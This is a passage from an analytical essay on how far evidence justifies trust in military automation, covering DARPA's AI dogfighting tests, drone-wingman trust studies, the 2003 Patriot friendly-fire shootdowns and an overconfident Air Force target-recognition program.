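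Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the ratio of wins to losses on national security grounds. ACE's manager, Ryan Hefron, argued that asking who won missed some of the point of the tests. He was probably right, because the team mainly wanted to show that machine-learned software could fly a fighter safely. But because the results were withheld, the public evidence of the AI's skill at fighting still comes largely from simulation.

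After a DARPA briefing in late 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He attributed this to speed, saying that the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act while the AI takes a microsecond. Quick reactions should help in almost any dogfight, but only if the software is reacting to correct information, so Kendall's qualification about how DARPA structured the test matters.

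Kendall said that ACE's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with the drone wingmen. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that he later flew in the X-62A himself, in May 2024. Such a flight is memorable, but it adds only one flight to the evidence.

Kohler quotes Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, as saying that every lesson from the project applies to any task for an autonomous system. That may be true of the lessons about testing such software safely, but it can't be true of the software's competence, because learning to dogfight doesn't teach an agent to find a missile launcher. The school's commandant, James Valpiani, was more cautious, telling Breaking Defense that there was still no way to certify an aircraft for flight if machine learning controls it.

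### How much a clean record can show

Twenty-one flights sounds like a respectable number, but a record without failures says less than people tend to assume. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its flights, and that each flight is independent of the others. The probability of n flights in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 5 per cent:

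(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 21 flights, this shortcut gives 14 per cent and the exact equation 13 per cent. The exact figure means that a system failing on 13 per cent of flights would still have a one-in-twenty chance of producing 21 clean flights, not that this system probably fails that often. The table gives exact values.

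| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to Heron's five wins, if a loss counts as a failure. An agent that lost 45 per cent of its fights with Banger would still win five in a row about one time in twenty. If the two were evenly matched, the agent would win 5–0 only about 3 per cent of the time, so the score is decent evidence that it was the better fighter under these rules. But we can't tell from the score whether the agent was slightly better than Banger or almost unbeatable.

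Even 13 per cent is too favourable for the X-62A, because officials said that the safety pilots did not use the switch during the dogfights, which were only some of the 21 flights. If there were ten such flights, a record without failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of 26 per cent. The software also kept changing, so the 21 flights did not all test the same system. If the final version made only three of them, those three alone could not rule out a failure rate of 63 per cent.

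Trials are also hard to count when several share a flight. In a later experiment, the X-62A performed 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*. If all 27 had gone perfectly and were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 11 per cent. But intercepts on the same flight share the weather, the aircraft and probably the software. If they were so alike that each flight amounted to one trial, the limit would be 31 per cent, and the right figure is somewhere between the two.

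Engineers also have evidence besides flights. They run many more simulations than flights, they can inspect the conventional parts of the software, and a safety pilot or an automatic cut-off can limit the harm from a failure. The 3/n rule does not include any of this and limits only what the flight record can show by itself. To show from clean flights alone that an agent fails less than once in a thousand flights, the Air Force would need about 3,000 of them, all with the same software. Engineers therefore have to rely mostly on the other evidence.

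### Why adaptation is harder to score than accuracy

A tester can measure a mine detector's accuracy on a fixed set of images, but an AI pilot's win rate depends on its opponent. Heron's agent won 80 per cent of its decided fights against Lockheed Martin's agent and every fight against Banger, but neither figure predicts how it would do against a Chinese pilot with different tactics and a different aircraft.

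The laboratory that ran AlphaDogfight rated its own agents with Elo scores, which come from chess. Elo gives each player a single number and uses the difference between two players' numbers to predict who will win. This works well if skill lies along one scale, but tactics can work like rock, paper, scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of Elo scores can correctly predict all three results, and the agent with the highest score could be consistently weak against one style of fighting.

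Training against many opponents reduces this risk. DeMay and colleagues used a varied pool partly to prevent overfitting, in which an agent learns the quirks of its practice opponents rather than how to fight in general. But the pool consisted of earlier versions of the same agent, so they could all share a blind spot that a human pilot would find.

A US Air Force project called Have Remy tried a different approach in 2025. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents to evade missiles, and students at the test pilot school then tested some of them on the X-62A. The engineers trained the agents in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random. An agent that copes with many slightly different simulated aircraft and missiles should also cope with a real aircraft, as long as real conditions fall within the simulated range. The best agents moved on to more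 realistic simulations, and at least five reached the final stage, about six live flights against simulated missiles.

The participants agreed that the agents' skills carried over from simulation to flight. They were not trying to measure how often the agents escaped, since some missiles were impossible to evade. A fighter pilot would expect most of the manoeuvres, but not all. Once, to turn left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose away, and the crew floated out of their seats before the jet dived.

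Pilots trusted Auto GCAS partly because its recovery resembled one they already knew. When the agent flies an unfamiliar manoeuvre, they can't easily tell whether it is a mistake or a better technique than their own. Judging the agent by whether it flies like a pilot would mark it down for any better technique it discovered, but it would take far more than six flights to judge it only by results.

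Random variation also prepares an agent only for the kinds of change its designers thought to include. To test whether the agent can handle other kinds, testers would have to hide some opponents from the engineers during training, then compare the agent's results against familiar and unfamiliar opponents. If the agent can learn from the new opponents, testers could also count how many fights it needs to recover. Each hidden opponent works only once, because the engineers know about it after the test. Accuracy tests can reuse the same images as long as nobody trains the system on them.

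It also matters whether a system adapts by itself or people update it. The X-62A's agents improved between flights largely because a skilled team revised them. Air Force Research Laboratory officials say the team can fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. That is impressive, but the ability belongs to the whole organisation. A drone over enemy territory without its engineers or a data link can use only what it learned before take-off.

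Retraining may make an agent better against the opponent that prompted the change but worse at something it used to do well. Earlier tests cannot show this because they tested a different policy. Engineers who retrain the agent often enough to keep up with opponents never build up a long test record, but leaving it alone to keep the record valid lets opponents learn to beat it. AI agents in command posts raise the same problem when their software changes in service.

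### Measuring trust while the AI flies

ACE's researchers wanted to measure trust during a flight, when the pilot might have to act on it, as well as by questionnaire afterwards. In their scenario, the AI manoeuvres the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot on board manages the wider battle. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes early flights in an L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa, in which cockpit sensors recorded pilots' physiological responses.

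SoarTech developed another set of measures for ACE, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, lists the signals SoarTech used. The physiological signals included heart rate, sweating and eye movements. The behavioural signals were whether pilots took back control and how much attention they gave to their other tasks. A pilot who trusts the AI should get on with those tasks, check the AI only occasionally and leave it in control.

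Each of these signals can mislead. A hard turn raises the heart rate, just as anxiety does, and an overworked pilot may stop watching the AI even without trusting it. Researchers therefore combine several signals and compare them with what pilots say. In one live-flight experiment, nine pilots ran a mission while an autonomous agent flew their jet through nine combat scenarios. Three signals looked promising when the researchers checked them against questionnaires: how often pilots disconnected the agent, how they divided their gaze, and their mental workload. But the researchers could not yet tell from these signals whether a pilot's trust was too high, too low or about right.

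Judging that also requires knowing how good the AI is. Taylor uses a scheme by Okamura and Yamada with three probabilities: the AI's actual chance of success, the pilot's estimate of that chance, and the pilot's own chance of success. Suppose a pilot would win 60 per cent of fights and the AI would win 40 per cent, but the pilot thinks the AI would win 80 per cent. The pilot will wrongly hand over control, which counts as overtrust under the scheme. If the AI would win 70 per cent and the pilot thinks it would win 90, this does not count as overtrust, because handing over is still the right choice. That is sensible for deciding who should fly now, but the overestimate could do harm later if a better opponent cut the AI's chances to 50 per cent and the pilot still thought it superior.

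SoarTech tried to correct such errors during the fight with a display in a virtual-reality cockpit. It showed whether the AI classed its position as offensive or defensive, warned of violent manoeuvres a few seconds ahead, and estimated the AI's chance of winning within the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the offensive/defensive indicator useful. The estimate was hard to calculate, and Taylor notes that it must be reliable to be useful. A separate assessor was meant to base it on how the AI had done in similar situations. The estimate would therefore be least reliable against an unfamiliar opponent, when the pilot would most need it.

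Taylor points out that calibrating trust sometimes means telling pilots to trust the system less, but published results so far deal more with raising trust. Smith and Schnell (2026) tested an aid that helps pilots divide their attention between watching the AI and doing other tasks in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, a study that ACE partly funded. Pilots flew live combat manoeuvres in an aircraft that the AI only appeared to control. With the aid, they performed their tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. Better performance and lower workload are useful in themselves, but the increase in trust is harder to interpret because the aid helped pilots watch the autonomy without making it more capable.

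None of these experiments isolated the effect of seeing a system learn. Breaking Defense reports that officials became confident enough to try real dogfights after the team had repeatedly revised the software, but by then they had also spent more time with it and seen more safe flights. To separate these influences, an experimenter could show two groups the same competent performance, but show only one group the poorer attempts that came before it. The experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues come fairly close. When an aid improved, people were slow to use it more, which suggests that trust grows only gradually as a system improves. However, the experimenters had not presented the aid as something that was learning.

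A system that has improved against past opponents gives people some reason to expect that engineers can improve it again, but much less reason to trust the present version against an opponent it has never faced.

### One unreliable drone among four

A pilot with drone wingmen has to judge several machines at once. In the pull-down effect, one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in the others, including those that work well. Joseph Lyons, who had earlier studied test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, looked for this effect in experienced fighter pilots. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment.

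Thirteen current and retired pilots, who had flown aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, used a realistic cockpit simulator. In each of six scenarios, they watched four drones for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable drone, and in the other two all the drones worked perfectly. The researchers could therefore compare how much the pilots trusted reliable drones with and without an unreliable one in the group.

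The bad drone did not significantly reduce pilots' trust in the good ones. Unreliable drones increased workload, and pilots who trusted the drones more reported lower workload. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, to test whether this would help pilots judge them separately, but it had no clear effect.

Lyons warned against relying on one small study. An experiment with 13 pilots can easily miss a moderate effect, so this result is stronger evidence against a large pull-down effect than against a smaller one. An earlier laboratory study, *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), did find spillover. Participants used two aids at once in a simulated search of an office building by ground robots. They could tell good aids from bad ones, but the reliability of one aid biased their trust in the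 other and how much they relied on it. The size and even the direction of the bias depended on whether they thought the aids were two people, two similar robots or two different robots.

Ross also found that people were less likely to agree with a human teammate who had made an obvious error than with a robot that had made the same error. This counts against the theory that people expect perfection from machines and punish their mistakes more harshly than human ones.

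The two studies may differ because of the pilots' experience, or because the pilots could see more clearly which drone was at fault. Keeping trust in each drone separate is not always right, though. If one drone has a damaged sensor, the others are as reliable as before. If it has a software flaw, every drone with the same software may have it too. Suppose half of all faults come from shared software and half from parts of a single aircraft. Once one drone has failed, there is about a 50 per cent chance that the others have the same fault, even if faults are normally very rare. A pilot who trusted the others as much as before would be making a serious mistake.

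### Drone wingmen in late 2026

The US Air Force calls its drone wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). In June 2026 it gave production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and to Anduril for the FQ-44. The awards came months early because, according to the Air Force, both designs had already met its mission requirements (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). The contracts cover the first 150 aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026). By the end of July the first FQ-44 built in Ohio had left Anduril's production line (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*).

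The Air Force now plans to have at least 500 CCAs by 2032, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. In December it announced that a prototype FQ-42 had launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay, as Singsit (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. A launch of this kind mainly shows that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly, and does not test how well software chooses when to fire.

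The Air Force buys that software separately. Its June announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, describes a plan to pair the aircraft with "easily updatable software". GovCon Wire's *GA-ASI, Anduril Awarded Air Force CCA Production Contracts* reports that six companies are competing to supply the software and that the Air Force expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. The Air Force is therefore building the aircraft before it has chosen the software that pilots will have to trust.

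This arrangement lets the Air Force replace poor software without replacing the aircraft, and update the software quickly when an enemy changes tactics. It also makes a drone's appearance a poor guide to its competence, because drones that look different could share a software flaw, and drones that look identical could run different versions and behave differently. Pilots who decide separately how much to trust each drone, as those in Lyons's simulator did, would need to know which software each one runs and how recently it changed.

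Kendall, who left office with the Biden administration, said at a discussion in July 2026 that operators have to "accumulate a basis for trust over time" through simulations and exercises (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). He also argued there that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, commanders should "let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*).

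The two positions are consistent, but the condition in the second is very hard to check. A simulated dogfight has a winner within minutes, while a decision to kill someone may prove wrong only after an investigation, and people may disagree about what the right decision was. Exercises can therefore build justified trust in how a drone flies and keeps formation much sooner than in how it selects targets.

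Others want to move quickly because attacks leave little time. At an Air Force conference in September, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons against drones, said that airmen need to trust their systems when they have seconds to respond to an attack. Barrett (2026) reports in *‘It’s not science fiction’* that Hiatt wants people to start inside the decision loop and eventually move outside it. Hiatt has a commercial interest in airmen trusting these systems, though he is right that nobody can review each of dozens of incoming drones. Another panellist, Colton Wood of Digital Force Technologies, argued that defences must keep evolving because the threat does. If he is right, the Air Force will have to keep repeating the exercises that gave airmen a reason to trust these defences.

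Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Permissions could follow the evidence more closely than a pilot's general opinion can, because they can differ by task. The Air Force could let a new software version fly in formation after a few weeks of exercises but not let it fire until it had a track record against opponents trying to beat it.

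## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: trust carried over to the wrong task

A good record at one task can mislead people about how well a system does another, and this is part of what went wrong with the US Army's Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003. A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, whose computer classifies whatever the radar tracks. The batteries' job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that they engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and the pilot of a third friendly aircraft fired on a Patriot radar.

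Nine interceptions are evidence of a good hit rate but not of a low false-alarm rate.

Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise it to fire, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Much of what is publicly known about how crews came to trust the system comes from him.

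### Three incidents in eleven days

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the British inquiry, the pilot was beginning his descent at about 18,000 feet when the jet's flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent a signal to the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should reply automatically with a code, and got no answer. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they fired. Their missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

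The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The crew could have waited if they had a minute, but probably not if they had ten seconds, though the two figures may start from different moments.

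The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. According to an unofficial account in StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If this is right, nobody was at the controls to notice that the target was an F-16.

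Commanders had become more cautious by the time of the third incident, on 2 April. Hawley writes that after the loss of the Tornado they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but would not fire until somebody had taken a second look and made a launcher ready.

A Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile to its command centre, and a second battery then did the same. According to the US Central Command findings in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher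 would fire once it was ready, and the director either did not know this or forgot it. Two interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command found that operators had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile, but Hawley says that radar interference had created a false track and that the interceptor's seeker, finding no missile there, picked up the jet instead. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

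### How crews came to trust the computer

At first, the Army did not trust Patriot's automatic mode. Studies that Hawley worked on before the system entered service in 1984 suggested that its rules could not handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably enough for use against aircraft. Crews were first instructed not to use automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriots had to stop Iraqi Scud missiles. A ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to handle each step of the interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army came home, in Hawley's words, "very full of itself regarding Patriot", and began to rely on automatic mode.

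Even the record against Scuds was doubtful. The military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, had claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that congressional auditors could confirm no more than four interceptions out of 47 missiles. One Scud that a Patriot battery failed to stop killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Patriots shot down no friendly aircraft in that war, which was some reassurance about false alarms, but there were anecdotal reports of close calls in which the computer had misclassified friendly aircraft.

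According to Hawley's 2007 review, a later series of operational tests showed the same weakness, with Patriot sometimes misclassifying what it was tracking. Developers looked for technical fixes but did not fully solve the problem, and nobody added the information to operator training or battle procedures. Users continued to believe that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, adds that allied pilots, however, feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them.

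The Army also trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", according to the Ministry of Defence summary. Their exercises covered generic threats and gave little practice in recognising false alarms. An Army board that investigated the shootdowns criticised the training for "rote drills". A crew could become very good at these drills without ever facing a case where it should doubt the screen.

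Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, but he could not persuade the system and training developers he spoke to. He therefore has some reason to favor an account in which the Army ignored good advice, and he takes several of his quotations from board reports that are still classified. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached the same conclusion about training as he did.

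Lee and See would say that the crews' trust lacked specificity. The crews had one opinion of Patriot, but they needed at least two, because it was good at hitting ballistic missiles and much worse at judging whether a target was a missile.

### How much one alarm was worth

Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, compared with nine missile engagements, and gave the ratio as 4,000 to one.

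Suppose the computer recognises 95 per cent of missiles and wrongly classifies one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. For each real missile, there are then on average 0.95 true alarms and four false alarms from the 4,000 friendly flights. Only about one alarm in five is real (0.95 of every 4.95). The table shows how this share, called the predictive value, depends on the error rate.

| Friendly flights classified as missiles | False alarms per real missile | Alarms that are right |
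|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 19% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 70% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 96% |

In the kind of heavy missile attack that calls for automatic mode, by contrast, a computer with the error rate in the second row would be right in 99.9 per cent of its alarms if missiles were as common as friendly flights.

The ratio of 4,000 to one is approximate. It is based on the missiles that Patriots engaged, but NBC News reports that Iraq fired 17 at Kuwait. With 17 missiles, there would be about 2,400 flights per missile, and 28 per cent of the alarms in the example would be correct. But a single flight could pass many batteries, each of which could make a mistake. If every flight had passed all of the roughly 60 batteries, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one per million would have produced two or three false alarms.

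The record of actual firings was better than the example. Of 11 engagements by US Patriots, nine were against missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 82 per cent were right. If the rough limit of 75 per cent from Drnec and colleagues is correct, most people would keep obeying alarms that were right that often. But this count leaves out false alarms that never led to a launch, so it understates the number of wrong classifications. Some crews had begun to doubt the computer, judging by an account in the AI Incident Database, which quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with a Patriot unit, describing operators who saw spurious missiles on their screens and wondered whether they were real.

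A second battery's report should normally settle such doubts. In the one-in-five example, a second alarm from a fully independent source would raise the chance of a real missile from 19 to 99.6 per cent. But Patriot radars were not fully independent. *Machine Failing* describes "ghost tracks", false missile paths that could appear when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft. If two batteries report the same ghost track, the chance of a real missile stays near 19 per cent. The operators near Karbala seem to have treated two reports with a shared cause as if each confirmed the other.

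By the rule for acting on alarms, v > C / (C + M), a 19 per cent chance that an alarm is real can still justify firing if letting a missile through would be more than about four times as bad as destroying a friendly aircraft. That is easy to believe of a ballistic missile that might carry a chemical warhead, but harder to believe of a missile aimed at one radar, even though people near the radar would also be in danger. When most alarms are likely to be false, a few seconds of checking are very valuable, but crews had learned to skip the check.

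### Why people check reliable systems less

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had spent a decade studying a milder version of this problem, which they called complacency.

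Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine was meant to detect system malfunctions but missed some of them. The share it caught stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, people monitored very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

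This experiment suggests that people who are busy with something else stop checking a machine once its behaviour has become familiar. It is often cited as proof that people stop watching reliable machines, but it compared constant automation with changing automation, and some of the constant automation was poor. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete for the operator's attention.

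Bailey and Scerbo tested reliability more directly in two studies, reported first in Bailey's *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004) and later in their journal article, *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007). Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching a display for failures. In the second study, they had to catch a single automation failure over three sessions. People monitored very badly at realistic levels of reliability. They got worse as they gained experience with a highly reliable system, and did worst when the display was hard to interpret. Trust rose with reliability, and people who trusted the system more monitored it less well. This last result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that trust made them careless.

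Missing a failure also doesn't prove that someone was complacent. Suppose an operator looks at a gauge for an instant once a minute, and each failure shows for ten seconds. The operator will miss about five failures in six. If failures happen once a year and looking more often would spoil a more important task, looking once a minute may still be the best way to divide attention. To establish complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that the operator looked less often than that, which can't be done from a detection score.

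The rational explanation fits the finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. It fits less well with their poor performance when the automation's reliability was constant, since participants whose automation was consistently unreliable had more failures to catch and so better reason to look.

These experiments explain only part of what happened in Iraq. Their participants overlooked something that a machine had missed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were watching the screen, saw the alarm and challenged the track, but wrongly believed what the screen showed. Hawley calls this automation bias, but the term usually applies only when people could have known better. The crew had no IFF reply and little contact with other units, so they had little evidence against the computer's classification. Knowing the computer's faults would have given them a reason to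 doubt it, but the Army had not told them about those faults.

The F/A-18 case is closer to the experiments. The tactical director had lost track of what the automation would do next, a common problem for people who supervise a machine instead of operating it. But too much trust doesn't fully explain the case, since commanders had put launchers on standby because they no longer trusted automatic mode. That precaution failed because it depended on everyone remembering which mode the batteries were in.

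### Failed equipment, isolated batteries and loose rules

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and only one of them, the crews' firing doctrine and training, involves trust. Another possible explanation is the failed IFF, which *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command blamed. The British inquiry agreed that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power loss that did not show in the cockpit, and that a reply to the encrypted challenge would have prevented the attack. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used.

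But this explanation also involves trust, because somebody had to decide what a missing reply meant. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. If only one friendly flight in 100 failed to reply, there would be 40 friendly flights without a reply for every enemy missile. A crew that knew this would not have treated a missing reply as strong evidence of an enemy.

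The crew that shot down the Tornado was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. But contact with other units does not always help. In the F/A-18 case, two batteries and a command centre were in contact, which made them more certain of a missile that did not exist.

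The British inquiry also found that the rules of engagement were not strict enough to keep a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft in self-defence. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have, which in effect set a low decision threshold. The Tornado was following the published procedure for returning to base, which did not take into account where the Patriots were.

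*Machine Failing* puts most of the blame much earlier, on how the Pentagon buys software. Raytheon developed Patriot's upgrades in a fixed sequence from requirements to testing, so operators could comment only when changes had become slow and expensive. Hawley recalls an early control panel so sensitive that an insect could have changed the settings, and the Army fielded it anyway because it had already paid for it. This explains well why known faults stayed in the software, but not why nobody warned the crews about them, which would have required a new lesson in training but no new code.

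*Machine Failing* also considers the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures are unavoidable in systems whose many parts interact quickly. The theory fits the ghost tracks, which would have been hard to foresee, but it fits the Tornado shootdown much less well, since tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

A working IFF, narrower criteria or a short delay would each probably have saved the Tornado. At 2.48 in the morning, the crew could control only the delay, but they had learned to act at once.

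### What the Army changed, and whether it lasted

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot batteries, first responded by barring them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask for approval. The order therefore protected aircraft by giving up much of the defence against missiles, the task at which Patriot had just done well. Patriots fired no more missiles in the campaign, and by luck Iraq launched no more for them to intercept. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

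The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the IFF, improving the links between air-defence systems, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. Britain arranged for aircraft to confirm after take-off that their IFF worked, and for a cockpit warning whenever it failed. More operator control helps only if the operators judge well. The crew of the USS Vincennes judged badly when they overrode correct data about an airliner.

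The Army then gave crews a new setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). Under this setting, Patriot cannot fire at a track until an operator explicitly consents. It serves the same purpose as leaving the launchers on standby, without the risk that readying them will start an attack. The Army also planned a larger command post for each battalion because it judged that two people in a van could no longer run an air battle safely.

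Training proved harder to change. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley considers the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong the most important change. But courses did not become much longer. His team showed in a trial that a different teaching method, with repeated practice on difficult cases, worked well. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the method. Routine transfers also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became experts.

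The Army ran an operational test of the new software and command post together in 2006. Simulated friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley's 2007 review. The crews had not met their training goals beforehand, so the test could not show how well the new equipment would work with better-trained crews. Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more skill than the Army's training standard provided, and the Pentagon's chief tester reached a similar conclusion after a later test.

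In 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not go as planned and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

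## Target-recognition software in unfamiliar conditions

Patriot crews trusted a system at one task because it had done well at another. Software can also fail at the task it was built for if conditions change in a way that looks trivial to a person. This happened when the US Air Force tested an experimental program for recognising missiles in sensor data.

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test of target-recognition software that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. The software at first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

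Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence in its answers, which was 90 per cent. That figure was the program's own estimate, not a measured score, though people sometimes retell the story as a fall in accuracy from 90 to 25 per cent. Simpson didn't say how accurate or how confident the program had been with the first sensor. But its confidence had not fallen nearly as far as its accuracy, so an operator who saw only the confidence score would have had no reason to worry.

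The public account omits many details, including the program's name, how many images it was given and what counted as a right answer. A program that misses three missiles in four and one that reports many missiles that aren't there could both be described as 25 per cent accurate, but they would require different precautions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the new angle may not have caused the whole failure. Military Times later described the result as accuracy "in real conditions", which goes further than Simpson's account of a test.

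### Why a good test score can disappear

Engineers train recognition software to find missiles by showing it labelled images and adjusting it until its labels match theirs. The program can come to rely on any pattern that helps it match them. Seen from the side, a missile on its launcher has a long raised outline and a distinctive shadow, but from overhead it is a thin strip that could be a pipe or the arm of a crane. If most of the training images with missiles also show sandy ground, the program may treat sand as evidence of a missile.

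Engineers usually hold back some of their images to test the finished program. If they choose these at random, the test images come from the same sensor, season and terrain as the training images, and often from the same flights. A program that has learned to look for sand will therefore do well in the test too. The score is a fair estimate of how the program would do on more images from the same source. Thousands more test images of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, but wouldn't show how well the program works in snow.

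A better test uses data from a sensor, region or season that was left out of training entirely. Leaving data out is hard for armed forces, which have too few images of some targets already. Defense One cites Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who blames this kind of brittleness on training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but an air force can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side. Researchers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images generated from real ones. These can supply missing angles, but they are only as accurate as the generator's depiction of what a real sensor would record.

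### How confidence can stay high while accuracy falls

A confidence score is the program's estimate of the chance that its label is right. Engineers can adjust the scores so that, on familiar images, labels with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time. This adjustment does not guarantee that the scores will be accurate on unfamiliar images.

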